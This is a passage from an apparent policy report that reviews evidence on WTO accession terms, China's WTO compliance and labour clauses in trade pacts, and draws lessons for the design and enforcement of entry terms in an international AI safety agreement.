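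Growth among the negotiators rose by about 2.5 points in the second and third years after application, but the effect had faded by the fifth. Growth rose again around entry, by about 3 points in the year before and 5 points in each of the first two years after. Applicants choose when to apply but have much less control over when they get in. For example, Mexico was the last working party member to sign a bilateral agreement with China, so China couldn't enter until Mexico signed.

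This test is clever but has two weaknesses. Most of the countries joined within nine years of applying, so the "after application" and "around entry" years overlapped, and the model had to divide the same growth between the two events. Applicants can also speed up or delay entry through the concessions they make. A government confident about its economy may find the last few concessions easier to make, in which case a strong economy brings about entry.

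Tang and Wei also used a statistical correction devised by the economist James Heckman. The first step predicts whether a country is a member from its income, its trade, the checks on its government and how often it votes with the United States at the United Nations. Errors in this prediction may reflect unobserved reasons for joining, such as a determined finance minister. The second step adds a term for those reasons to the growth equation. If the term has a clear effect on growth, those reasons have probably distorted the original estimates.

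The correction term had no statistically significant effect, which is reassuring but does not rule out selection, because a weak test can miss a real bias. With the correction, the negotiators' gain was 2.3 points in each of the first two years after entry, about half the original estimate. In the year before entry, it was again 0.6 points and not significant. The corrected version also omits the allowance for each country's usual growth rate, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

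In *Joining the Club*, Davis and Wilf model how long countries took to apply and then to get in, and argue that political alignment with existing members matters more than the gains from trade in determining who joins. Members can use their discretion to recruit friendly governments, including some that are not yet free traders. If Davis and Wilf are right, the fear that only committed reformers apply may be exaggerated. But governments with powerful friends may also receive aid, loans and investment around the time they join, and researchers studying growth could mistake the effects of that money for the effects of entry terms.

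### Weak governance

Tang and Wei studied the 15 countries in their sample that joined from 1995 onwards. They counted the commitments in each working party report and combined the counts with World Bank scores for regulation and the rule of law. Making more commitments was associated with faster growth, and the relationship was stronger in badly governed countries, even though these have the least capacity to carry out demanding terms. They suggest that outside commitments partly substitute for good government at home.

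This would be good news for an AI agreement, because some of the states it most needs may have no independent regulator, but the evidence is thin. Apart from China, every country had between 17 and 29 commitments. In one version of the test, "many" meant more than 27, so Georgia, with 29, counted as having many and Croatia, with 27, as having few. Only nine of the countries had poor governance by this measure. The counts also vary between researchers. Tang and Wei counted 147 commitments for China, whereas later researchers counted 82.

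Tang and Wei contrast their results with a 2005 study by Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee, who found that International Monetary Fund (IMF) loan programmes did not generally raise growth and may have lowered it. They suspect, but did not test, that WTO commitments last longer because they bind a country for as long as it remains a member, while a government may reverse IMF reforms once the programme ends.

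### An index made from questions

Brotto and colleagues looked more closely at the negotiations themselves. They used data on 150 developing and transition economies from 1951 to 2019 and focused on the 36 countries that joined the WTO between 1995 and 2023, of which 32 entered their regressions. Since the dates of individual reforms were mostly unavailable, they went through hundreds of negotiating documents and counted the questions that each applicant had answered. Their index for a given year is:

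index = questions answered so far ÷ questions answered by the end of the negotiations

The index starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the negotiations finish. Viet Nam, for example, answered 3,511 questions in all, 655 of them before its first working party meeting in July 1998, so its index then stood at about 0.19.

A rise in the index from 0 to 1 was associated with 2.7 percentage points more growth. At the index's average value of 0.56, this comes to 1.5 points. This headline result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The estimated effect was about 2.1 points in countries whose negotiations took longer than the median and 0.5 points in the rest, which the paper suggests is because longer talks involved more reform. But the paper also cites research showing that countries with more capable bureaucracies finish sooner, so a long negotiation may reflect a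 shortage of officials as well as the severity of the terms.

Growth might speed up negotiations, rather than the other way round, so they used instrumental variables. This meant finding something that affects an applicant's progress but has no other connection with its growth, and using only the progress it predicts. They chose the progress of the nearest other applicant, or of the one that joined at the closest date, since the same negotiators often handle several accessions at once. The estimates barely changed, at 2.2 to 2.6 points for a full rise in the index.

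They also ran falsification tests, in which a real effect ought to disappear. The effect on growth was roughly zero when they gave each applicant's index to a randomly chosen country, and negative when they moved it to random years. A general upward trend in the world economy therefore cannot explain their result.

A regional recovery could still explain the apparent effect of entry terms on growth. Seventeen of the 32 countries were in the former Soviet Union, eastern Europe or Mongolia. Neighbours there slumped and recovered together, so a neighbour's progress in negotiations could predict a country's growth even if entry terms had no effect. Average growth among the 32 was −2.0% in the five years before application and 3.1% in the five years after. It rose by only 0.7 points around entry, about the same as among former colonies that joined without negotiating. The results survived when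 Brotto and colleagues left out China, several countries that joined the EU, and the six countries whose growth changed most. However, none of these checks removes the post-Soviet recovery as a whole.

They found that only 12 of 34 countries had the same chief executive at application and at entry. In most cases a later leader finished what an earlier one had started, so the applying government's enthusiasm cannot be the whole explanation. This point about selection matters for any agreement with a long entry process.

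### From a question to a decree

The exchanges between applicants and members show things that growth regressions cannot. Brotto and colleagues reproduce the exchanges that led Comoros to end the monopoly on rice imports held by ONICOR, a state company. In June 2020, a member asked why a country with a law promoting competition let only one company import ordinary rice. Comoros replied that rice was a staple and that it wanted to keep the monopoly to secure supply, quality and stable prices.

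A year later, the members asked Comoros to end the monopoly before accession. They argued that competition would serve its aims better, and said they were not asking it to privatise the company. Comoros said it was considering the idea and planned a study. By May 2022 it had asked the World Bank to assess the effects and was thinking of giving ONICOR a new role managing emergency stocks. That October, the members offered to negotiate when the change would take effect, provided Comoros changed the law before joining. The decree ending the monopoly followed in June 2023.

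Several things seem to have helped. Members made a specific request and repeated it for three years. They left the company in place, so the government did not have to abolish an institution it valued, and a study by an outside body gave the government a respectable reason to change its mind. Members of an AI agreement could use much the same approach with a state that lets a single government laboratory run its own safety tests, by asking for a second tester and leaving the laboratory in place. This is an inference from one case about rice, and the documents end with the decree, so they do not show whether private importers ever brought in a shipment.

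Other requests achieved less. Late in Viet Nam's negotiations, members urged it to include in its new investment law a closed list of the sectors in which foreign investment was subject to conditions. Viet Nam declined, saying that the law had to be stable but the list might change, and that it would put the list in a government decree instead. Drafters should watch for this, because a government can quietly lengthen a list of exemptions kept in a decree.

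These exchanges also show a weakness in the index. It counted Viet Nam's refusal as one answered question, the same as an answer that announced a reform. Because the index is a share, it measures how fast a country got through its questions but not how many it was asked. Mongolia answered 146 and Ukraine 3,810, but both finished at 1. Brotto and colleagues show that countries that were asked more questions tended to pass more laws, with a correlation of 0.77. That supports using the number of questions as a rough guide to the amount of legislation, but it does not show that officials applied the laws.

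### Effects on institutions

If entry terms work, they should improve the institutions that carry out policy. Basu, Ognivtsev and Shirotori (2009), in *Building Trade-Relating Institutions and WTO Accession*, tested this for UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. They used difference-in-differences to compare 21 new WTO members with other developing members from 1995 to 2004. Their main measure was the Heritage Foundation's Index of Economic Freedom, which combines ten scores in areas such as property rights, regulation and banking. Accession was associated with a higher score, and the improvement was clearer in later years than in the year of entry. In their simplest model, the increase equalled about a fifth of the gap between Madagascar, which had not been through a WTO accession, and Lithuania, which had.

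One of the ten scores is for trade policy, however, so a country that cuts its tariffs to join the WTO raises its index even if its courts and ministries work as before. Basu and colleagues got similar results with a second index, which covers investment conditions, law and order, and the quality of the bureaucracy. That index relies on the perceptions of analysts, who may well think better of a country because it has just joined.

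Results on other measures are less favourable. Basu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Michael Ferrantino that found no apparent link between accession and the World Bank's governance indicators. Brotto and colleagues found that regulatory quality and reforms in trade, finance and product markets advanced as negotiations progressed, but labour market reforms and other measures of governance did not. The improvements were mostly in areas that WTO members ask about. If an AI agreement required a competent incident-reporting office, a joining state might set one up, but there would be little reason to expect its courts to improve as well.

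Basu and colleagues also found that neither income nor the quality of institutions explained why some countries accepted heavier terms than others. Cambodia's terms contained as many commitment paragraphs as Jordan's, although Jordan's income per person was about five times higher. Existing members asked for more from countries with a larger share of world exports, where they had more to gain commercially. China, Saudi Arabia and Chinese Taipei averaged 68 paragraphs, and the other new members about 29.

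This complicates any study that attributes good results to deep commitments, since large exporters may attract investors whatever they promise. It also suggests that some applicants may lack the capacity to comply. Complying with just four WTO agreements would have cost Cambodia an estimated $120 million a year for five years. An applicant that cannot afford to carry out a condition has a strong incentive to pass the required law without implementing it.

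### Does membership increase trade?

Interest in entry terms owes much to the economist Andrew Rose's 2004 finding that members of GATT and the WTO did not appear to trade more than non-members. If joining a trade organisation does not even increase trade, it is hard to see how it could reform a country's courts or ministries.

One reply was that Rose had misclassified many countries. Brotto and colleagues describe research showing that numerous former colonies had rights and duties under GATT before they formally joined, so counting them as outsiders made membership look less useful than it was. Arvind Subramanian and Wei replied in 2007 that the average combined very different effects. GATT had let most developing countries in without asking them to open their markets, and their trade changed little. Developing countries that joined after the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created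 the WTO and set stricter terms, traded about 30% more than those that had joined earlier. Mario Larch and others estimated in 2024 that the effect of joining was 140%.

Estimates of the effect range from nothing to 140%, so any figure for its size calls for caution. There is more agreement that entry terms matter. Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, argue that states gain more from membership when they must change their policies more to join. They compared states that joined within days, without opening their markets, with others that negotiated for more than a decade, and found larger trade gains where accession was more rigorous. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* reports a related pattern across the whole organisation, in which GATT and the WTO each increased trade most when they had the fewest members and less as more countries joined.

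Chemutai and Escaith (2017), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Economic Effects of WTO Accession*, are a partial exception. They built a different index that gives more weight to the kinds of commitment members request most often. They found that accession raised trade as a share of the economy by more than 5 percentage points, even when they left out ten unusual countries, including China. But the depth of a country's commitments, unlike accession itself, was then no longer statistically significant. Their results for investment were weaker still. For foreign investment, they misread a p-value of about 0.25 as three-to-one odds in favour of a benefit. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong if accession had no effect.

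They also acknowledge that many countries in their comparison group were reforming in the 1990s under IMF and World Bank conditions, which would make accession look less effective than it was. They add that it is unclear when accession begins to affect an economy. It could be when a deal becomes likely, when the country signs, or when its reforms take hold.

### Why growth is a poor guide to compliance

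Growth can rise after entry whether or not a country keeps its promises, because other members lower their barriers to its exports and investors may arrive expecting reforms that never come. A country could also carry out every commitment and grow no faster, if the commitments were bad for it or a financial crisis struck. The growth studies therefore do not meet the application test for lasting reform, and their only evidence on the persistence test is that growth stayed higher for some years.

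The WTO estimates are even less useful for predicting the size of an effect in AI. Trade reforms are supposed to make a country richer, so growth is a sensible measure of their effect. A duty to report incidents or delay a training run is meant to prevent accidents, and it may cost money. An applicant to an AI agreement should not expect 1.5 points of extra growth from accepting inspectors, and faster growth would not show that the inspectors had detected anything.

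The studies also don't show which conditions a drafter should keep. WTO applicants accepted about 40 commitments each on average and passed 136 laws. The estimates cover the whole package, so five of the 40 commitments may have produced nearly all the benefit. Tang and Wei lacked good measures of individual reforms, and Brotto and colleagues leave the question of which reforms matter most to future research.

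In the WTO record, countries that had to negotiate their entry terms did better after joining than countries that did not. Selection probably does not explain all of the difference, but I would not put a number on the rest.

An AI agreement could make the effects of its entry terms easier to measure than the WTO's by starting to collect evidence before the first state applies. Its secretariat could record how many incidents developers report, how quickly officials follow them up and how often inspectors get the access they request, both in applicant states and in any outside states willing to share the figures. It could also log each question members ask an applicant, the reply, the legal change that followed and what officials were doing to apply that change two years later. If applicants then had to meet the same condition on different dates, researchers could compare conduct before and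 after each date to test single clauses, which nobody has managed with the WTO.

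## Writing terms for a different economic system: China in the WTO

China asked to resume its place in GATT in July 1986 and became a WTO member in December 2001. A working party began examining the request in 1987, according to the WTO report on the accession. The talks took so long partly because existing members doubted that ordinary trade rules would work for an economy that the state largely ran.

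WTO rules were designed for governments that restrict trade through published measures, such as tariffs and quotas. If a state company is the only permitted importer of wheat, a lower wheat tariff achieves little, because the company can decline to buy. State banks can subsidize steel mills through cheap loans without any law mentioning a subsidy. Members also feared that China would flood their markets with exports at prices officials had influenced, and that its provinces would ignore what Beijing had signed.

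GATT had admitted planned economies before. Poland's tariffs meant little, so in 1967 it promised instead to raise its imports from members by at least 7% a year. But *China and the World Trade Organisation* (2019), a paper from the think tank Bruegel, notes that the system had handled socialist countries and big trading nations, but never a country that was both.

Many Western politicians had hopes for China as well as fears. Du and Kong (2020), in *Explaining the Limits of the WTO in Shaping the Rule of Law*, quote President Clinton, who in 2000 called a vote for normal trade relations a step towards a China "more respectful of the rule of law at home and abroad". The WTO's legal demands were more modest. Members must publish their trade rules, apply them impartially and let an independent body review officials' decisions. Du and Kong note that these demands fit a "formal" idea of the rule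 of law, which an undemocratic state can satisfy. China could therefore have kept every promise it made without carrying out the political reform that some people expected.

### A protocol for one member

A WTO accession protocol normally has a standard text of no more than two pages. The main text of China's protocol ran to 11 pages, with nine annexes and 143 paragraphs incorporated from the working party's report (Qin, 2003, *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System*). The protocol contained many WTO-plus obligations, which are duties that go beyond the general rules and apply only to one new member. Earlier entrants had accepted a few, such as a promise to keep reporting on privatisation. China's obligations covered the publication of trade rules, review by courts, the conduct of provinces, the setting of prices and the treatment of foreign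 investors.

Other terms gave existing members extra rights against Chinese goods. For 12 years, section 16 let a member restrict imports of a Chinese product that disrupted its market. Disruption was easier to prove than the "serious injury" that the general rules require, and the restriction could apply to China alone. The United States used the section in 2009 to put a 35% tariff on Chinese tyres, and China challenged the tariff and lost. Unlike the safeguard clauses in EU accession treaties, section 16 applied even if China had kept all its promises. It was also easy to enforce, because the country that feared harm ran the procedure itself.

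### Export duties

Section 11.3 of the protocol in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) required China to eliminate taxes and charges on exports. The main exception was a list of 84 products, each with a maximum rate. Most WTO members remain free to tax their exports, and many do.

A complainant could show a breach by comparing the export duties China published each year with the public list of products it was allowed to tax and the maximum duty on each. China broke the term if it taxed exports of an unlisted product or exceeded a listed maximum, whether or not the duty harmed anyone.

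In March 2012 the United States, the EU and Japan complained about China's export duties and quotas on tungsten, molybdenum and rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. China replied that it was conserving scarce resources and protecting the environment. WTO rules contain exceptions for such aims, but the Appellate Body, which heard appeals in WTO disputes, had held in an earlier case on raw materials that China could not use them to excuse duties that breached section 11.3. The quotas fell under the general rules, so China could argue conservation, but the panel found that they served industrial policy. China lost before the panel in March 2014 and on appeal that August. It dropped the quotas in January 2015 and the duties in May, just over three years after the complaint.

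In 2016 the United States and the EU challenged export restrictions on other raw materials, and China removed those too. In October 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China announced new export controls that covered rare earths. It later agreed to suspend them until 10 November 2026, according to *美方不满中方这么做，但不敢公开谴责* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026) reports that American pressure to ease China's rare earth controls has had limited results. These controls gave China leverage through licences, which section 11.3 does not cover because the members who wrote it named only taxes and charges. The controls may or may not break the WTO's general rules, which have an exception for security.

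Qin objected to such terms long before this litigation. WTO members can renegotiate their individual tariffs, but the rules of conduct are supposed to be the same for everyone, and members can hardly ever amend them. Under GATT those rules had varied from country to country, which made the system notoriously confusing. The WTO's founders set out to end that, but they left the terms of entry open, so existing members could still write special rules for one applicant. Qin accepted that stricter duties might improve trade with China, but argued that rules for a single member are incompatible with a system of general rules and cause trouble in WTO disputes.

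The export cases largely support this. China and another member could tax exports of the same metal for the same environmental reason, and only China would be in breach. Section 11.3 also has no end date. By removing the simpler option of a tax, it may have pushed China towards quotas, which WTO rules restrict for every member. An AI agreement could avoid much of this by attaching extra duties to a situation, such as government ownership of a frontier developer. Every member in that situation would then owe the same duties, including the founders, who might draft more carefully as a result.

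### Price comparison and subsidies

Section 15 concerns anti-dumping duties, the extra tariffs that a country may charge on imports sold below their normal value, which is usually the price in the exporter's home market. If the state holds that price down, comparing it with the export price hides the dumping. Section 15(a) therefore let members set aside Chinese prices and costs unless the Chinese producers could clearly show that their industry operated under market conditions.

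Suppose a Chinese firm sells a box of bolts for $10 abroad and $11 at home. The dumping margin is the difference divided by the export price:

(11 − 10) ÷ 10 = 10%

If the investigator instead uses a price of $16 from another country, the margin is:

(16 − 10) ÷ 10 = 60%

The firm has done nothing different. Most of the duty comes from the investigator's choice of comparison.

Section 15(b) similarly let members measure subsidies against benchmarks from outside China where Chinese ones were unsuitable, although they were supposed to try adjusting the Chinese figures first. For example, if a state bank lends a company $100 million at 4%, and every other Chinese bank also charges 4%, the loan appears to contain no subsidy. Compared with a 7% rate from outside China, the loan saves the company $3 million a year.

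China could not breach either provision, because both gave rights to other members. It could escape section 15(a) early by establishing that it was a market economy, but each importing country set the test in its own law, and that country had industries that benefited when China failed. The protocol also set part of section 15(a) to expire after 15 years, on 11 December 2016, whatever the state of China's economy.

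When the date came, the two sides disagreed about what had expired. The United States and the EU argued that the remaining text still let them set aside Chinese prices, but that their investigators now had to prove the case for doing so. China said the deal had been for 15 years only and immediately brought disputes against both. It did not proceed with the American case and suspended the European one, so the WTO published no ruling. Zhou, who studied the surviving records of the US-China negotiations, gives the fullest account of the disagreement in *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*. Zhou sides with China, arguing that its negotiators thought the rule discriminatory and accepted it only with an end date that did not depend on China becoming a market economy.

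The members could have avoided the dispute by adding a sentence on which method would apply from 12 December 2016. A temporary rule in an AI agreement should likewise state what applies after it expires. If a new member's laboratories face extra inspections for five years, the text should also state what inspections they face after that.

### Annual review

The United States demanded a special review. A provision of the U.S. Code (2000) made yearly WTO reviews of China's compliance an American negotiating aim. Section 18 of the protocol created the Transitional Review Mechanism, under which WTO councils and committees examined China's progress in their own fields every year for eight years, with a final review by the tenth year. China had to supply specified information for these reviews. The General Council then considered the results and could make recommendations.

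According to the minutes of a 2006 WTO review meeting, the United States said this was necessary because earlier entrants had put their trade regimes in order before joining, while members had let China in when it still had thousands of laws and regulations to change.

The mechanism had no way to establish or penalize a breach. Members could ask about a late reform and China could give its account, but nobody ruled on who was right. Since the General Council works by consensus, China could also block recommendations about itself. *Monitor With No Teeth*, an article on the first two years, reports that by 2003 the United States, other members and academics thought China was lagging in many areas.

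Similar questions later helped end the rice monopoly in Comoros, which was still applying to join the WTO. Members' questions had much less influence on China because it had already joined.

The special reviews ended in 2011, and China returned to the ordinary reviews that every member undergoes. Zhou recounts that in 2021 the WTO Secretariat still found large gaps in the information on China's industrial subsidies, although China claimed to have notified them fully in 2019. Such a review is probably worth having as a source of evidence. An AI agreement would also need someone who can make a finding, and a consequence that the reviewed state cannot veto.

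### China's record in disputes

Members achieved more when they brought formal complaints. By 1 October 2021 they had filed 47 disputes against China on 34 separate matters, because several countries may challenge the same measure. Of the 34 matters, 27 were complete, 15 through settlements and 12 through rulings that China then implemented, fully or in part. Six were still in litigation and one had lapsed. Seven of the completed matters concerned China's own anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties. In the other 20, Zhou rates China's compliance as better than that of the other major players.

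China abolished tax rebates for domestic chip producers, export subsidies for "famous brands" and wind power subsidies that depended on using local parts. It also revised rules that kept foreign companies out of electronic payments. *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It* (Lester and Zhu, 2018) describes a 25% charge on car parts imported as kits, when the tariff on parts was 10%. China repealed the charge by the end of August 2009, seven months after the WTO adopted the ruling against it.

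Films were the one major failure. The United States had challenged China's rule that only state companies could import books, recordings and films, a rule China kept partly because it made censorship easier. The ruling did not cover censorship itself. China let other companies import books and recordings but not films, apparently because the state companies involved resisted. It then agreed to admit more American films, which compensated the United States but did not fix the breach.

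This is a good record, but it probably overstates how well the protocol worked. Governments tend to bring cases they can prove, so the 34 matters are not a fair sample of China's obligations. Two of the settlements, over textiles and sugar, lack detailed information on what China changed. Zhou also acknowledges that several repeals suited China's own plans. For example, China already meant to open the cultural sector gradually, and ending the export duties fitted its industrial reforms. The selection effect can therefore appear within a single country's record, because some of the reforms that complainants win are ones the government was willing to make anyway.

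Zhou identifies weaknesses in the dispute system that make even a good record less meaningful. A losing member has to end its breach but does not have to compensate other members for the years before the ruling, so it can benefit from delay. Zhou calls such breaches temporary. Excluding cases on anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties, every litigated dispute took at least three years from the first consultations to implementation, and the one on books and films took five. The car parts case took about three and a half years, and by its end China's car industry was the second largest in the world by output.

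A member can also repeat a breach, because a ruling binds the parties only on the matter in dispute. The 2016 complaints about raw materials are the clearest example, since China was using the same kind of restriction on different products. When China loses an anti-dumping case, its commerce ministry normally opens a new investigation and keeps the duty in place during it. For example, China imposed duties on American chicken in 2010, lost the resulting case, and kept duties in place until February 2018.

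Finally, a member can comply and then adopt a new measure with a similar purpose. After China dropped the car parts charge and various car subsidies, it heavily subsidised electric vehicles. The earlier disputes did not prevent this, because they concerned different measures.

Other members exploit the same gaps. The United States, for instance, kept using "zeroing", a way of calculating dumping margins that leaves out sales at non-dumped prices, despite a series of rulings against it. Zhou concludes that China has merely become as sophisticated as other members. That is a fair defence of China, but the gaps would still be a problem for an AI agreement, where a delay of three years could cover several generations of frontier models. Such an agreement would need a provisional decision, perhaps within weeks, to suspend a disputed training run or the member's access to chips while the case continued.

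### Paper compliance and the American case

Webster (2013), in *Paper Compliance*, accepted that China had a strong record of changing its laws after WTO rulings but argued that this was mostly compliance on paper (surface compliance, in the terms used earlier). Webster argued that China had left many inconsistent regulations in place and that its political and legal systems gave officials various ways not to comply.

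The part of the charge about unimplemented rulings looks weaker now, because films are the only major failure on Zhou's later list. The rest is harder to dismiss, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Zhou. China opened the right to import books, but it remains unclear whether officials judge applications by the published criteria. A 2020 law forbids officials to force foreign investors to hand over technology, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials still do so. China also reportedly restricted imports of Australian coal by informally instructing state-owned importers, which left Australia no published measure to challenge. Zhou mostly applies the adoption test and Webster the application test, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

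American officials' broader complaint is about China's economic system. Katherine Tai said in a statement from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2025) that after 23 years of membership China still had a "state-directed, non-market approach" to trade. An earlier USTR report attributed most of the harm "not to China's periodic non-compliance with existing WTO rules" but to the daily effects of its state-led system, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*. USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), published in March, covers "Adoption of Market-Oriented Principles" and "Compliance with WTO Rules" under separate headings, and still lists films and export restraints among its specific trade concerns. In October 2026 a senior US trade official again criticised China for keeping a non-market system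 and accused it of targeting entire industries for global dominance, according to The Star's *US criticises China's WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026).

China's government rejects all of this. According to the South China Morning Post's *China slams US 'smear tactics' in WTO assessment*, it called one of the American reports groundless, said it had fulfilled its promises to the WTO, and accused Washington of covering up its own violations. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, issues its own reports on American compliance, and in the 2025 edition it called on the United States to revoke its "reciprocal tariffs".

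China has a reasonable complaint about American compliance with WTO rulings. In 2017 it won a ruling against American anti-dumping methods, and more than three years later MOFCOM complained that the ruling had brought China only "paper value". In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), almost nine years after the ruling, the United States was still promising to "consult with interested parties" about how to comply.

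Most of what each side says about China can be true at once. China repealed many of the specific measures others challenged. It also kept an economy in which the state directs banks, companies and prices to a degree that other members dislike, and few of its accession terms dealt with that directly. USTR (2026) came close to saying so when it called existing WTO rules "inadequate" to deal with excess capacity, after a panel ruled in January 2026 against US energy tax credits in a case China had brought. If the rules do not cover a practice, a country that engages in it may not be breaking them.

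Some in Washington have stopped trying to change the system. Asked about efforts to persuade China to consume more and export less, the current Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told Brown (2026), in *U.S. trade chief calls trying to change China's economy "crazy"*, "We did that for 25 years with our best people, and everything got worse." China's accession terms required neither change. Michael Froman, who held the post under President Obama, still wants a coalition of countries to press China to rebalance its economy.

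### Naming a measure and a test

Drafters might conclude from this that a condition should specify a measure and a way to check it, and should not rely on membership to change a state's politics. China's terms allow a rough test of this idea because they ranged from very specific to very broad.

| Accession term | What a complainant had to show | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No export duties beyond the listed products | A published duty that broke the limits | China repealed the duties after complaints |
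| Open rights to import books, recordings and films | A regulation that reserved imports for state companies | China complied except on films |
| No approval of investments in return for technology | Pressure from officials, often unwritten | China changed its laws, but practice is hard to check |
| State companies buy and sell on commercial grounds only | The reason for a company's decisions | No member had used the term when Zhou wrote |
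| Market forces set prices in every sector | The state's influence on prices | No member had used the term when Zhou wrote |

The terms with a visible test did better. Nobody could bring a case over the hope that trade would make China more liberal, and China ranked 88th of 128 countries and jurisdictions for the rule of law in 2020 on the World Justice Project's index, which Du and Kong cite. But the table contains only five terms, and the pattern has exceptions. The promise on film imports was as clear as the one on books, and China still broke it, so a precise term may fail where powerful state bodies stand to lose. The broad terms mostly went untried rather than failing. Zhou thinks members should use them before asking for new ones, whereas the Bruegel paper recommends that members write their unstated assumptions about market economies into the treaty.

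Precision also has a drawback, as the rare earths case shows. A state that promises to abolish export duties can still restrict exports through licences. A drafter can reduce this problem by naming the conduct that matters as well as the usual instrument, and by covering other measures that have the same effect. The broader wording will cause more arguments about what counts, so someone needs the authority to settle them quickly.

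If an applicant directs its own AI companies, a condition to "develop a culture of safety" would be as hard to enforce as China's promise that its state companies would act commercially. The members could instead require that no developer start a training run above a stated size until an outside laboratory has filed a test report. Inspectors could check those reports against the data centres' records of power and chip use. The Australian coal episode suggests also adding a clause under which an unpublished instruction to a state-owned laboratory can breach the agreement just as a published law can.

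## Choosing between reform before and after signature: labour terms in trade pacts

The United States and the European Union have put labour standards into many of their trade pacts. To make partners meet them, they have either held a pact back until the partner changed its laws or accepted a promise backed by penalties. Labour terms probably resemble AI safety duties more closely than tariffs do, because a breach happens inside a workplace and the people who see it may be afraid to complain.

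### Reform in anticipation

In *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (2012), Moonhawk Kim argued that countries improve labour rights before a trade agreement to become acceptable partners for the United States. The US Trade Act of 2002 tied eligibility for an agreement to labour rights, which gave governments that wanted one a reason to improve their record first. Kim studied US trading partners from 1982 to 2005, using a logit model to estimate how a country's circumstances changed the odds that it would strengthen labour protection. According to *Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?* (Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2026), Kim found that countries were more likely to strengthen protection before ratifying an agreement than after it took effect.

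The main weakness is that the data cover little time after the agreements took effect. The first agreements under the 2002 Act, with Chile and Singapore, took effect in January 2004, so the data include only two years of conduct after entry for those countries and less for later partners. The United States may also have picked partners that were already improving, which would again be a selection effect.

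Other studies disagree with Kim about timing. Postnikov and Bastiaens studied the EU's partners from 1980 to 2010 and found that labour standards tended to improve after signature, which they credited to the EU's reliance on dialogue and practical help. *Do Female Workers in Developing Countries Benefit from Labor Provisions in PTAs?* (Ahmad, Raess and Thome, 2023) reports doubts about that study, which covered only 18 countries and may have misclassified some agreements. Giumelli and Van Roozendaal compared 19 of America's partners, taking into account what each had to do before ratification, and found that the labour terms, however strict, had no significant effect on labour rights.

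Even if Kim is right, a state can sometimes gain entry with only minor reforms. Hafner-Burton's *Trading Human Rights* (2005) describes how the United States repeatedly refused trade benefits to Côte d'Ivoire, partly over human rights, and then granted them in return for a few minor advances. The Ivorian government supported an industry protocol on child labour in cocoa and began drafting labour laws, but serious violations of civil and political rights continued. Colombia, by contrast, had to complete numerous commitments before the US Congress approved its agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Rights Provisions in Free Trade Agreements (FTAs)* (2018).

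### Benefits that members can suspend

Hafner-Burton was mainly interested in what happens after a state joins a trade pact. She studied 177 states from 1972 to 2002, using a five-level scale of political terror, including murder, torture and detention without charge, that other researchers had coded from Amnesty International's annual reports. She called a pact "hard" if members could withhold its benefits over human rights violations, and "soft" if it mentioned human rights but did not allow this.

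States in at least one hard pact were less repressive the following year, after allowing for their income, democracy, trade and previous level of repression. For a state at the worst level, the predicted chance of staying there fell from 47% to 40%. Human rights treaties and soft pacts had no statistically significant effect.

In Hafner-Burton's main model, the estimated effect was nearly the same for hard pacts (−0.255) and soft ones (−0.265), where a negative number means less repression. Only the estimate for hard pacts was statistically significant, but that is not evidence that hard terms work better than soft ones. The other two measures of repression favour hard pacts more clearly. The results are therefore less clear than people often suggest when they cite them as proof that binding terms work and non-binding ones don't.

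Her results may also reflect the EU's influence more than that of trade pacts in general, since 88% of the states in hard pacts also had trade agreements with the EU. The effect remained when she allowed for this, and also after a statistical correction for selection. But later research that matched members with similar non-members suggested that trade agreements were unlikely to affect human rights once selection was taken into account.

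Hafner-Burton's cases show more clearly how suspension can work. After the Rwandan army attacked people in a refugee camp, the European Community withheld reconstruction money until the government took action against those responsible. In 1995 the government agreed to prosecute them, and payments resumed on conditions. Zimbabwe gave up the benefits rather than reform, and Hafner-Burton blames failures with China and Russia on the weak resolve of those making the threats. A state with a leading AI developer would probably resemble China more than Rwanda, because other members would have more to lose by punishing it.

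### Better laws, similar workplaces

Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso ran the newest large test, covering 105 developing countries from 1995 to 2021. They scored labour rights separately in law and in practice, using ratings of eight areas such as forced labour, working hours and collective bargaining. The average score was 8.9 in law and 4.6 in practice, so the countries protected these rights far less in practice than in law.

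They counted labour terms as binding if the pact included a way to settle disputes over them, and measured depth by how many possible topics the terms covered:

binding depth = (share of obligation topics + share of cooperation topics + share of dispute topics) ÷ 3

A country bound on 13 of the 39 obligation topics, 4 of the 12 cooperation topics and 8 of the 24 dispute topics would score one third. Countries with better labour rights might be more likely to sign such pacts, so the study used instrumental variables, the method described earlier for the WTO. The study predicted each country's labour terms from how often its trading partners included such terms in their own agreements.

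Deeper binding terms improved rights in law but had no discernible effect in practice, so they widened the gap between the two. Non-binding terms had no significant effect on law or practice. The study can't isolate which part of a binding pact produced the better laws, since 75% of the agreements with labour terms contained obligations, cooperation and dispute procedures together. Its ratings of practice also depend on US State Department reports, which may miss small improvements.

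Several other recent studies find the same gap. *Social Clauses in Free Trade Agreements* (Bazillier and Rana, 2025) found that enforceable terms led countries to ratify more conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, but did not reduce violations in practice. Pacts that set up institutions for cooperation increased ratification and reduced violations. *Pursuing Environmental and Social Objectives through Trade Agreements* (Francois, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023) used data on more than 120 countries and found no evidence that labour terms improved outcomes.

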